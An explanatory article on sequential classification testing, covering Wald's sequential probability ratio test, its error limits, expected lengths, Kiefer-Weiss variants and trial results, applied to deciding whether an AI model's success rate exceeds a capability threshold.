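# Sequential classification testing: deciding whether an AI model exceeds a capability threshold

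## The question and the terms it needs

Sequential classification testing is a method for deciding whether an examinee is above or below a set level. The examiner gives test questions one at a time or in small batches, and stops as soon as the answers support a verdict at error rates chosen in advance. Statisticians developed the method for factory inspection in the 1940s. Educational testers later adapted it to pass-or-fail examinations of people, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to AI models.

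An evaluator might need to decide whether a new model can repair a certain class of software flaw more than half the time. The evaluator has 500 such tasks. The model works on each one as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps, and a specialist then checks the repair. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, puts the cost of one complex run of a leading model at $5 to $15. A single pass through the 500 tasks would then cost $2,500 to $7,500, plus the specialist's fee. In Bhardwaj's own example, a team runs each of 50 scenarios 100 times, so checking whether its agent has got worse takes 5,000 runs and costs $25,000 to $75,000 each time. Other testing is cheap enough that there is little reason to stop early. Bhardwaj's experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents per run.

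### A score or a verdict

Estimating a model's success rate and deciding whether it is above 50% can require very different amounts of testing. Suppose an evaluator plans a test of 20 tasks and the model solves 18. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve at least 18 in only about 2 of 10,000 such tests, so there is little doubt that this model's rate is above 50%. The estimate of the rate is still imprecise, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If the model had solved 11 of the 20, the evaluator could neither estimate the rate precisely nor decide whether it was above 50%.

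Educational testers have long distinguished between estimating a person's ability precisely and classifying that person into one of a few levels, a division Eggen (2008) sets out in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply the same division to AI models in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, which lists separate stopping rules for an evaluator who wants a narrow interval around a score and for one who wants to know which side of a threshold the model is on. A verdict requires more testing when the result is close. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, warn that comparing two closely matched models may use almost the whole benchmark.

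Most tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities require a verdict on whether the model has the capability. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, developers name the capabilities before testing for them. Some developers begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. This is a sequential test, and its error rates depend on its stopping rule, which must be written down.

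### Items, trials and the two false verdicts

An *item* is one test question or task, and a *trial* is one attempt by the model at one item. The distinction hardly matters for human examinees, because they remember questions they have seen. A model can retry an item with no memory of earlier trials, and it may succeed on one trial and fail on the next because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The evaluator marks each trial 1 for success or 0 for failure. The *item pool* is the set of items from which the evaluator draws the test, here the 500 repair tasks. The *cut* is the level that separates above from below, here 50%.

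The evaluator can wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the cut (a *false "above" verdict*) or that it does not (a *false "below" verdict*). The permitted rates of these errors are *alpha* and *beta*, respectively. No test of practical length can separate a model at 49.9% from one at 50.1%, so the evaluator also sets an *indifference gap*, a small range around the cut within which either verdict is acceptable. For example, Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, requires a correct verdict only when the success rate is at or above a target, or at or below a specified lower rate.

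Alpha is the rate at which the procedure wrongly returns "above" for models that lie below the cut, not the chance that a particular "above" verdict is wrong. If 95 of 100 models lie below the cut and 5 above, a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction will produce, on average, 4.75 false "above" verdicts and 4.75 true ones, so half of its "above" verdicts will be wrong.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the verdict is for. In a licensing examination for doctors, a false "above" verdict lets an incompetent doctor treat patients, whereas a false "below" verdict delays a competent one by some months and makes them pay a second fee. The same would hold for a test that admits a model to medical work. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a false "below" verdict is worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards. A false "above" verdict only leads the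 developer to add safeguards or run further tests that the model did not need. Evaluators therefore cannot simply borrow the customary figures. Bhardwaj's cost estimate uses an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, as does the worked example in *ConSol* (2025), an early application of sequential testing to language models. In a danger test where "above" is the alarm, alpha limits false "above" verdicts and beta limits false "below" verdicts, so these figures allow the worse mistake twice as often.

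### Two scales for the cut

The simplest scale is the *success rate over the pool*. Each item has some probability that the model will solve it on a single trial, and the success rate is the average of these probabilities. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write it for a pool of N items as

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability of success on the first item, and so on. A model that always solves 250 of the repair tasks and never solves the other 250 has a success rate of 50%. So has a model that solves each of the 500 on every second trial. The figure also belongs to the pool as much as to the model: if someone replaces the hardest hundred tasks with easy ones, the success rate goes up and the model is no better than before.

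*Ability*, the other scale, tries to separate the two. It is a model's position on the scale of an item response model, a statistical model that gives the chance of success on each item for an examinee at each position. Eggen uses a common version, the two-parameter logistic model:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, and a and b describe the item. The *difficulty* b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The *discrimination* a determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b.

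Eggen's simulations supply realistic numbers. They use a bank of 250 mathematics items for adult learners, with an average difficulty of 0 and a typical discrimination of 3.09. The cut is at an ability of 0.1, and the average learner's ability is 0.294. On an item with b = 0 and a = 3.09, a learner exactly at the cut has a 58% chance of answering correctly, and the average learner has a 71% chance. If the discrimination falls to 1, the chances become 52% and 57%, and an answer is much weaker evidence about which side of the cut a learner is on. If the discrimination stays at 3.09 and the difficulty rises to 0.5, the chances fall to 23% and 35%.

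Ability has no natural zero and no natural point that means 50% success. The testers set the origin and unit of Eggen's scale by restricting the item parameters. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do more than half of the tasks in a pool has to average the items' chances of success over the pool at each ability, then put the cut at the ability where that average reaches one half.

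This extra work lets different examinees take different items and still be compared on one scale. A model that solves 60% of a hard set may be more able than one that solves 70% of an easy set, and the item parameters show whether it is. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to a bank of medical questions, re-estimating each language model's ability after every answer and then picking the unused item that was most informative at that estimate. But someone must first estimate the parameters from many earlier examinees' answers, which turns the pool into a *calibrated bank*, and Eggen notes that adaptive tests then treat those estimates as exact. For 500 new repair tasks that only a handful of models have attempted, the success rate may be the only usable scale.

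### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

In a *fixed-length* test, the evaluator sets the number of items before testing begins. In a *sequential* test, the evaluator applies a rule after each answer or batch of answers to decide whether to stop and declare the model "above" the threshold, stop and declare it "below", or continue. Running an ordinary test at the 95% level after each item and stopping at the first significant result raises the error rate above the intended 5%. For a short test, the errors can be counted by hand.

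Suppose a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% attempts each item once, and an evaluator applies an ordinary two-sided 5% test after every item. The test rejects 50% if a 50% model would have less than a 2.5% chance of a success count at least that high, or at least that low. Five successes in five items have a 3.1% chance, as do five failures, so the test cannot reject yet. Six successes in six items have a 1.6% chance, as do six failures, so the test has wrongly rejected 50% for 3.1% of such models by the sixth item. It can next reject at the ninth item, where eight successes or eight failures are enough, which adds another 2.3%. The error rate is 5.5% by the tenth item and keeps climbing, because each repeated test is another chance for a lucky or unlucky streak to cause a wrong rejection.

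*Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* lists the rates for longer runs. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe published the classic calculation for yes-or-no data in 1969. A 2014 blog post, Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's*, checked their calculation by simulating 10,000 tests of each length.

| Checks, one after each result | Yes-or-no results (*Interim analyses*) | Yes-or-no results, simulated (Statistics in Seattle) | Continuous measurements (*Interim analyses*) |
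|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 37.4% |

At a true rate of 50%, errors are split equally between false "above" and false "below" verdicts. Over 100 items, about 11% of models exactly at the cut would therefore receive a false "above" verdict, against the 2.5% the evaluator thought the test allowed. Checking less often helps only a little if the number of checks stays high. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school study in which the researchers checked the results after every ten pupils, and with 100 checks, 37.6% of studies gave false positives. Allowing more items does not solve the problem, because a test of this kind with no limit on length is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

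*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) attributes the problem to the length of the test, which is now random and depends on the data being tested. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. Hsu and Shekhar point out that they have their stated coverage only when the number of questions is fixed in advance.

An evaluator who has promised a particular alpha needs a stopping rule that keeps it, though some Bayesian statisticians deny that the choice of when to stop requires any correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds that a posterior probability depends on the prior and the data and not on the reason for stopping. The principle is right about the posterior, which is the probability that this model lies above the cut, for someone who accepts the prior. But alpha limits how often the procedure wrongly passes models that lie below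 the cut, and an evaluator who stops at the first favourable posterior can exceed that limit.

One way to fix this is to make each check stricter. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recall McPherson's advice to medical researchers that testing the data ten times at the 5% level gives an overall error rate of nearly 20%, while testing ten times at the 1.07% level keeps it at 5%. Arviv and colleagues apply a correction of this kind to AI benchmarks. The other way is to replace the ordinary test with one designed around stopping from the start.

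### From factory inspection to AI models

Abraham Wald developed this approach during the Second World War and published it in 1945. His test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answers so far are at the upper end of the indifference gap than at the lower end, and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed band. It was first used in quality control, for example to decide whether 80% of a factory's products met the specification or only 50%. Richard Ferguson's 1969 dissertation used the test to decide whether a pupil had mastered a unit of work; Eggen records that Ferguson set a maximum length and treated all items as equally difficult. In 1983 Mark Reckase combined Wald's test with item response models, which let items differ in difficulty. The first uses on language models had narrower aims than classifying a model. *ConSol*, in March 2025, used Wald's test to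 stop sampling answers to a question once one answer clearly dominated, and *E-valuator* (2025) tested, while an agent was still working, whether its run would end in a correct output. Work in 2026 assessed the AI system itself. Wang used Wald's test to certify a system's success rate, Bhardwaj applied it to the pass rates of agents and added "inconclusive" as a third verdict, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) used e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose error guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops.

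## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

### Two points instead of one cut

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald (1945) published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares two exact success rates by tracking their likelihood ratio. A single threshold does not specify those rates, because many rates lie on each side of it. A model above 50%, for example, could have a success rate of 50.1% or 90%. Choosing two rates very close to the threshold makes the test long, because they produce almost the same results. An SPRT between 49.9% and 50.1%, with both error rates at 5%, would use about 330,000 items on average for a model at either rate.

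The evaluator therefore sets the two ends of the indifference gap, the *low point* and the *high point*, some distance apart, for example at 40% and 60%. Alpha then limits the error rate for a model at the low point, and beta limits it for a model at the high point. Models outside the gap are even less likely to be misclassified. For example, a model at 30% is less likely than one at 40% to pass by luck. The test does not guarantee either limit for models inside the gap.

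Eggen notes that the gap can reflect the examiner's indifference as well as the limits of measurement. The examiner's indifference is the better guide to how wide the gap should be. If a developer would handle a 42% model and a 58% model quite differently, a gap from 40% to 60% is too wide, even if it keeps the test short.

### The likelihood ratio and its limits

Write L for the low point and H for the high point. A model at H gets an item right with probability H and wrong with probability 1 − H, and likewise for L. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is

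LR = (H / L)^r × ((1 − H) / (1 − L))^w

With the gap from 40% to 60%, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each wrong answer divides it by 1.5. Evaluators usually track the natural logarithm of the ratio instead, because adding is easier than multiplying. Each right answer adds 0.405 to the logarithm, and each wrong answer subtracts the same amount.

The two steps are equal only because the low and high points are symmetric around 50%. Welch and Frick, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing in Instructional Settings*, work through a case with a low point of 40% and a high point of 85%. A right answer then multiplies the ratio by 2.125 and a wrong one by 0.25, so one wrong answer cancels nearly two right ones. The student in their example answers wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, which takes the ratio from 1 to 0.25, 0.53, 0.13, 0.033 and 0.008. The student fails after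 the fifth question because the ratio is then below the lower limit of 0.026.

Wald's limits depend only on the permitted error rates. The evaluator declares the model "above" when the ratio reaches (1 − beta)/alpha, declares it "below" when the ratio falls to beta/(1 − alpha), and otherwise gives another item. If both rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, or 2.944 and −2.944 on the log scale.

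A short argument shows why these limits work. Consider all the sequences of answers that end in an "above" verdict. Each of them is at least 19 times as probable for a model at 60% as for a model at 40%, since otherwise the test would not have stopped there. The same must hold for their total. Let a be the actual rate of false "above" verdicts at the low point and b the actual rate of false "below" verdicts at the high point. The "above" sequences have a total probability of 1 − b at the high point and a at the low point, so

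1 − b ≥ 19a

The "below" sequences give 1 − a ≥ 19b in the same way. So neither error rate can exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. In general, a is at most alpha/(1 − beta), b is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. The argument assumes that the test is certain to stop eventually. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves this by showing that the chance of still testing after n answers shrinks at least geometrically as n grows. An evaluator who needs alpha and beta as strict ceilings can instead use 1/alpha and beta as the limits, which are 20 and 1/20 in the example.

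The actual error rates are usually below the permitted ones because the ratio tends to overshoot the limits. In the example, the log ratio is 2.838 when right answers lead wrong ones by 7, just short of the 2.944 limit, and 3.244 when they lead by 8. The test therefore stops when right answers lead or trail wrong ones by 8. At a lead of 8, the ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. Every sequence that ends in an "above" verdict is therefore about 25.6 times as probable at 60% as at 40%, so 1 − b = 25.6a. Since a and b are equal by symmetry, both are 1/26.6, or about 3.8%. Stopping at a lead of 7 would give 5.5%, which is too high.

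### How long the test runs

The test now depends only on the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This difference starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with each answer, and the test ends when it reaches 8 or −8. The process is called a random walk, and its average length takes only a few lines to work out.

For a model at exactly 50%, each answer changes the lead from d to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability. The squared lead becomes (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1, so it grows by 1 per item on average. The squared lead is 64 when the test stops, so the expected test length is 64 items.

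At other success rates, the lead drifts. A model at 60% gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per item. Its tests end at a lead of 8 in 96.2% of cases and at −8 in the other 3.8%, so the average final lead is 7.4 and the average test length is 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 items. A model at 80% gains 0.6 per item and almost always finishes at 8, so it needs about 13 items on average.

| True success rate | Chance of an "above" verdict | Expected test length |
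|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 40% | 3.8% | 37 |
| 45% | 16.7% | 53 |
| 50% | 50% | 64 |
| 55% | 83.3% | 53 |
| 60% | 96.2% | 37 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 13 |

A fixed-length test with 5% error rates at the same two points needs about 65 items, with 33 right answers as the pass mark. When the model's true accuracy is 40% or 60%, the SPRT needs 43% fewer items on average. This figure slightly understates the saving, because the SPRT's actual error rates are 3.8%. A fixed-length test with those error rates would need about 77 items, which makes the saving 52%. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the average saving at 50% or more in many cases.

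Test lengths vary widely around these averages. About one in eight tests of a 60% model runs past the fixed test's 65 items. For a 50% model, 18% of tests run past 100 items and 2.6% past 200, so an evaluator with a budget also needs to set a maximum length.

When the steps up and down are unequal, the same reasoning gives Wald's approximate formula. At the high point, the expected length is roughly

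[(1 − beta) ln((1 − beta)/alpha) + beta ln(beta/(1 − alpha))] / [H ln(H/L) + (1 − H) ln((1 − H)/(1 − L))]

The numerator is the average log ratio when testing stops, and the denominator is the average change in the log ratio per answer. For the low point, the numerator becomes alpha ln((1 − beta)/alpha) + (1 − alpha) ln(beta/(1 − alpha)), and the denominator uses L instead of H as the chance of a right answer. The formula ignores how far the log ratio overshoots the limit, so its result is somewhat low. In the example, it gives 33 items instead of 37.

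The test assumes that each answer has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. Items of unequal difficulty can still satisfy this assumption if the evaluator draws them at random from a large pool and gives the model one trial at each, because each draw then has a chance of success equal to the model's success rate over the pool. If the easy items came first instead, an average model could build up a lead of 8 before reaching a hard one.

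### What an "above" verdict establishes

At a true rate of exactly 50%, the two verdicts are equally likely. A model at 49% gets an "above" verdict 42% of the time, and a model at 45% gets one 17% of the time. An "above" verdict is therefore good evidence that the model's rate is higher than 40%, but it does not show that the model solves more than half of these tasks.

An evaluator who wants that claim must put the low point at 50%. If the high point stays at 60%, the test becomes about four times as long. Wald's formula gives roughly 130 items at either point, compared with 33 for the wider gap. Moving the high point to 70% shortens the test to about 32 items, but a model at 60% then falls inside the gap and gets a "below" verdict about half the time.

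For a dangerous capability, where a false "below" verdict is the worse mistake, the gap should move down instead. If a 50% success rate is already concerning, the high point should be 50% and the low point perhaps 30%. A model at 50% then gets a "below" verdict with probability at most beta, subject to the approximation in Wald's limits. With the original gap, it would get that verdict half the time.

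### The shortest test, at two points

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any SPRT minimizes expected test length for examinees at both the low point and the high point it compares. No other test has a shorter expected length at either point if its error rates at both are no larger than the SPRT's actual rates.

The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. Allowing a test to run longer for models at 40% cannot make it shorter on average than the SPRT for models at 60%. The theorem covers only tests whose error rates are no higher than the SPRT's actual rates, so in the example it applies to tests with errors of at most 3.8%. A test that used the full 5% could be slightly shorter.

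The theorem does not cover any other success rate, and between the two points the SPRT can be inefficient. Suppose the evaluator keeps the two points at 40% and 60% but lowers both error rates to 0.1%. The required lead becomes 18. The test then needs about 90 items on average for a model at 60%, but 18², or 324, for a model at 50%. A fixed test with the same actual error rates would need about 250. *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* and *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) both warn that an SPRT can take longer on average than the fixed test it was meant to improve on.

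It is awkward for the test to use the most items on models in the gap, since the evaluator has already accepted either verdict for them. Lorden (1980) argued that a short test typically matters more between the two points than at them. In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss had posed the corresponding problem of finding, among all tests that keep the two error rates, the one with the smallest maximum expected length across success rates.

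*2-SPRT'S and The Modified Kiefer-Weiss Problem of Minimizing an Expected Sample Size* (Lorden, 1976) gives a simple and nearly optimal answer. The evaluator picks a third rate inside the gap, 50% in the example, and runs two one-sided tests at once. One test compares 50% with 40%, and if the answers favour 50% strongly enough, the evaluator rules out 40% and declares "above". The other compares 50% with 60%, and the evaluator declares "below" if the answers rule out 60%. The first test to finish decides the verdict.

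Wald's argument also shows where to put the limits. Suppose each test finishes when its ratio reaches 10. The sequences that end in "above" are then at least 10 times as probable at 50% as at 40%. By symmetry, their total probability at 50% is one half, so their total at 40% is at most a tenth of that, which is the permitted 5%.

The lead that the model needs now shrinks by about one for every ten items. A model that gets everything right must answer 11 items instead of 8. A lead of 8 is enough from the 34th item on, and a lead of 5 from the 65th. The test cannot run beyond 103 items, because by then any lead is enough. This makes the test slightly longer for very strong and very weak models, but puts a firm limit on the time spent on models near the cut.

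Lorden calculated that this double test is more than 99% efficient for normally distributed measurements. *An Efficient Approximate Solution to the Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Huffman, 1983) extended the method to asymmetric cases. For exponentially distributed data, Huffman's version came within 2% of the smallest possible worst-case length.

Computers can now find the optimal test itself for right-or-wrong data. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, assign a penalty to each kind of error and work backwards from the last permitted item. At every possible score, they compare the penalty for stopping with the expected penalty for continuing. This gives the shortest possible test at one chosen success rate. They then adjust that rate until it is also the rate at which the test runs longest. The method found a solution in every case they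 tried, but they doubt anyone will prove that it always does.

The gain is moderate at ordinary error rates. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares tests of 30% against 50% with both errors at 5%. An SPRT with Wald's standard limits has a worst-case expected length of 56.9 observations. These limits are stricter than necessary, and tuning them so that the actual error rates come close to 5% reduces the length to 50.8. A test built for the Kiefer-Weiss problem reduces it to 45.2, so about half of the total improvement comes from tuning the limits. An evaluator who expects most models to be far from the cut loses little by using Wald's test. If successive versions of a model are gradually approaching the cut, many of them will fall in the gap, and Lorden's test is the better choice.

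### Trials with students

Theodore Frick tested the SPRT on students' recorded answers in studies published in 1989. A computer replayed the answers in random order and compared each early SPRT verdict with the verdict from the complete test. The low point was 60%, the high point was 85% and both permitted error rates were 2.5%. According to Welch and Frick, the SPRT needed about 20 items to reach a verdict, while the complete tests had 97 and 85 items. Its verdicts differed from those of the complete tests less often than the permitted error rates allowed, even though the items varied widely in difficulty.

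A replay cannot show how students behave when they know their answers determine the length of the test. In 1993, Welch and Frick published a live trial with 38 volunteers at Indiana University and a pool of 85 questions on computers in education. They told each student to expect a short adaptive test followed by a conventional one. The second test was actually the rest of the pool, so every student answered all 85 questions.

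For 20 of the students, who received the questions in random order, the computer also ran a plain SPRT without telling them. The SPRT did not control when their test ended. The low point was 63% and the high point 90%, both taken from the results of 185 earlier students, and the error rates were 1%. The SPRT reached a decision after 23.4 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 13.0.

Welch and Frick checked these verdicts in two ways. One was a likelihood ratio computed from all 85 answers, in which each question had its own chances of success for masters and for non-masters. It classified 19 of the 20 students, and the SPRT verdict matched for 18 of them. The other student failed under the SPRT but passed on the full test. One error in 19 is more than the permitted 1%, but 19 students are far too few to show whether the true error rate was above 1%. The two methods were also more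 likely to agree because the 85 answers include those that produced the early verdict.

The other comparison used an ordinary pass mark of 85% with a 98% confidence interval around each student's full score. It gave a clear result for only 12 students, and the SPRT agreed on all of them. The intervals for the other eight included 85%, yet the SPRT had passed seven of them. This happened because, with points at 63% and 90%, the likelihood ratio tends towards a pass for any student whose true rate is above about 79%. A student at 82% will therefore usually pass a test whose nominal pass mark is 85%. Welch and Frick had taken the points from typical masters and non-masters, so the range between the points was not centred on the pass mark.

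### AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's technical report *AgentAssay* uses the SPRT to check whether an AI agent has got worse after a change. The evaluator runs the agent on the same scenario repeatedly, so each observation is a new trial of one item. The high point is the pass rate the agent is supposed to have, and the low point is that rate minus the smallest drop worth detecting.

Bhardwaj's worked example tests a success rate of 90% against one of 80%, allowing a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline and a 10% chance of missing one. Bhardwaj gives expected lengths of 52 trials for an agent still at 90% and 34 for one that has fallen to 80%, but Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases. At 90%, the log-likelihood ratio must change by 1.99 on average to end the test, and it changes by an average of 0.0367 per trial. At 80%, the corresponding figures are 2.38 and 0.0444.

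Bhardwaj's figure of 109 trials for a fixed-length test also doesn't match the formula the example cites, which gives 190. The usual calculation for testing one agent against two fixed rates gives about 101, so the SPRT saves a little under half of the trials in both cases, whereas Bhardwaj's example gives a saving of 69% when the agent has got worse.

The reduction in trials was larger in the experiments. Across ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions each, the SPRT stopped after 22 trials on average, compared with 100 for the fixed-length test. But the agents passed every trial, and an SPRT always stops at the same point when every trial is a success, so the reported test length has a standard deviation of zero. The 78% reduction applies to agents that never fail, and an agent that passes 90% of the time would take longer to test. The experiments also give no evidence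 about error rates, because no agent's pass rate fell. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation.

Repeated trials of one item fit the assumption of a constant success rate better than trials from a mixed pool do, but they may not be independent. Bhardwaj notes that some model providers store responses and return them when an input is repeated. In the example, 20 successes in a row are enough for a pass. If 19 of them were stored copies of the first, the agent would have passed with evidence from only one trial.

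Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", which sets the starting likelihood ratio from trials of an earlier version. This weakens Wald's guarantee. If the ratio starts at 3 instead of 1, an "above" verdict needs only a third as much new evidence, and the upper bound on the rate of false "above" verdicts triples. Bhardwaj gives the same kind of bound and considers the increase small when the warm start uses at most 20 earlier trials. But with points at 90% and 80%, 20 earlier successes multiply the ratio by 10.5, which exceeds the upper limit of 9.5, so the new version would pass without being tested.

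## When a yes-or-no decision needs fewer items than a score

A pass-or-fail test can be shorter than a test that measures how good each candidate is. Thompson (2010), in *Advanced Methods of Designing Tests for Pass/Fail Decisions*, gives the usual reason: licensing bodies only have to pass or fail people, so precise scores "are not needed". Applied to AI models, the argument has four premises:

- The decision depends only on which side of the cut the model is on.
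- A gap around the cut is tolerable, so close cases may go either way.
- Most models lie well away from the cut.
- Testing can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

All four can fail, and they contribute very different amounts to the saving.

### Two sources of saving

Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 items. Deciding whether the rate is 40% or 60%, with both error rates at 5%, takes about 65 items if the number is fixed in advance. Wald's test, which can stop early, takes about 37 on average for a model whose true success rate is 60%. Of the 347 items saved, 319 come from deciding between two rates instead of estimating one, and 28 come from stopping early.

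This comparison overstates how many fewer items a yes-or-no decision needs, though, because the score has a margin of 5 points on either side and the gap has 10. A score with a margin of 10 points takes only 96 items. Accepting twice the margin therefore accounts for 288 of the 347 items saved, and it shortens a score just as much as a decision.

A yes-or-no decision needs 65 items instead of 96 because the test must account for only one kind of error for each model. A model at 40% can only be wrongly passed, and a model at 60% can only be wrongly failed. A confidence interval must account for errors in both directions.

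The saving is smaller if the gap is narrowed to 45%–55%, which gives the decision the same 5-point margin as the original score. A fixed-length test then takes about 268 items, 30% fewer than the score needs, and stopping early cuts the average to 136 for a model at either end of the gap.

Stopping early also has practical limits. An evaluator who runs tasks in batches of 50 cannot stop at 37. In their experiments, Arviv and colleagues made their first check after 600 items and checked again after every 100 more. Running tasks one at a time can also take longer than running them all at once. If an agent needs two hours per task, 37 tasks in sequence take about three days, while 65 tasks in parallel take two hours. Early stopping is most useful when each trial is expensive and the evaluator has time to wait.

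### How length grows with the error rates and the gap

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, states the basic limit on the length of a sequential test: the number of observations needed is about log(1/alpha) divided by the divergence between the test's two hypotheses. The divergence is the average amount that one answer adds to the log-likelihood ratio when one of the hypotheses is true.

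Suppose a model's true score is 60% and the gap runs from 40% to 60%. Each answer moves the log likelihood ratio by 0.405, and the lead of right answers over wrong ones grows by 0.2 per item on average, so the divergence is 0.2 × 0.405, or 0.081. With alpha at 5%, log(1/alpha) is 3.0, and 3.0 / 0.081 is 37 items. The exact match with Wald's test is partly luck, since the formula ignores wrong verdicts and the distance by which the ratio overshoots its limit.

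The length therefore grows with the logarithm of one over the error rate and with the inverse square of the gap. The gap's effect is squared because a narrower gap weakens the evidence in two ways. With a gap from 45% to 55%, each answer moves the logarithm by only 0.201 instead of 0.405, and a model at the high point gives only 0.1 more right answers than wrong ones per item, instead of 0.2. Halving the gap halves both numbers, so their product falls to a quarter and the test becomes four times as long.

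The table applies these laws to gaps centred on 50%, with alpha and beta equal. The fixed lengths use the normal approximation. The sequential lengths are exact averages for Wald's test with its standard limits.

| Gap | Each error rate | Fixed length | Sequential, model at either end of the gap | Sequential, model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (40%–60%) | 10% | 39 | 25 | 36 |
| | 5% | 65 | 37 | 64 |
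| | 1% | 130 | 59 | 144 |
| | 0.1% | 229 | 90 | 324 |
| 10 points (45%–55%) | 10% | 163 | 88 | 121 |
| | 5% | 268 | 136 | 225 |
| | 1% | 536 | 225 | 529 |
| | 0.1% | 945 | 349 | 1,225 |
| 5 points (47.5%–52.5%) | 10% | 655 | 352 | 484 |
| | 5% | 1,080 | 543 | 900 |
| | 1% | 2,159 | 902 | 2,116 |
| | 0.1% | 3,810 | 1,397 | 4,900 |

Narrowing the gap lengthens a sequential test more than lowering the error rates does. Cutting both error rates from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction, makes the test about two and a half times longer, while halving the gap at the same error rates makes it about four times longer. A test with a 20-point gap and error rates of 0.1% needs about a quarter as many items as one with a 5-point gap and error rates of 10%.

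The number of items needed for a score follows the same inverse-square law as the number needed for a yes-or-no decision, so finer resolution takes many more items in either case. Hsu and Shekhar note that the width of a score's confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 therefore raises the number of items from about 384 to about 1,537.

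If the model is at the edge of the gap or beyond it, early stopping saves a larger share of the fixed test's length as the permitted error rate falls. With the 5-point gap, it saves 46% at a 10% error rate and 63% at 0.1%. If the model is in the middle of the gap, the saving disappears at low error rates, as it did with the 20-point gap in the previous section. At a 0.1% error rate, Wald's test is then 29% longer than the fixed test.

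Balsubramani also measured how many more items actual tests take than the theoretical minimum, using published data that included items from a national science assessment. For Wald's test, the largest part of the excess usually came from the test making fewer errors than its guarantee allowed. Tuning the limits, as described in the previous section, removes some of that excess.

### How many models lie near the cut

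Even with a narrow gap, the test can need few items if the model's accuracy is far from the gap. With the 5-point gap and 5% errors, Wald's test needs right answers to outnumber wrong ones by 30. A model that gets 80% of items right gains 0.6 per item on average and reaches that lead after about 50 items, compared with 900 for a model at 50%. The average saving over many models therefore depends on how far their accuracy is from the gap.

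Published savings for human examinees already assume a particular distribution of ability around the cut. Thompson simulated 10,000 candidates per test design, using a bank of 500 multiple-choice items and a cut that about 69% of candidates would pass. A fixed test of 100 items classified 95.2% of them correctly, while Wald's test classified 95.7% correctly with 39 items on average. If ability follows the standard bell curve, which a 69% pass rate at that cut implies, about a fifth of the candidates were inside the indifference gap, and the other four fifths kept the average number of items low.

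Thompson still had to cap the test at 200 items, because a candidate exactly at the cut could otherwise have used up the whole bank. Doubling the fixed test from 100 items to 200 raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most candidates were far enough from the cut that the extra items could not change their result, and for many of the rest even 200 items were too few.

Results for AI models depend just as much on the group being tested. Arviv and colleagues used a public leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. They discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This removed 86 models early and reduced the share of available samples used from 50% to 30%. If the remaining models still needed about half of the samples, the discarded ones must have used only a few per cent each.

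The saving was smaller for a more typical deployment decision. Arviv and colleagues drew pairs from the 15 best models and tested whether one beat the other by at least 2 points. These tests used 63% as many samples as a fixed-size comparison would have. The best models had similar scores, as a developer's current model and its proposed replacement often do.

### A coin toss at the threshold

Manufacturers have the same problem when they approve a production process. An engineer measures a sample of parts and calculates a capability index, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. A common rule approves the process if the index is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, analysed how often this rule leads to the wrong decision.

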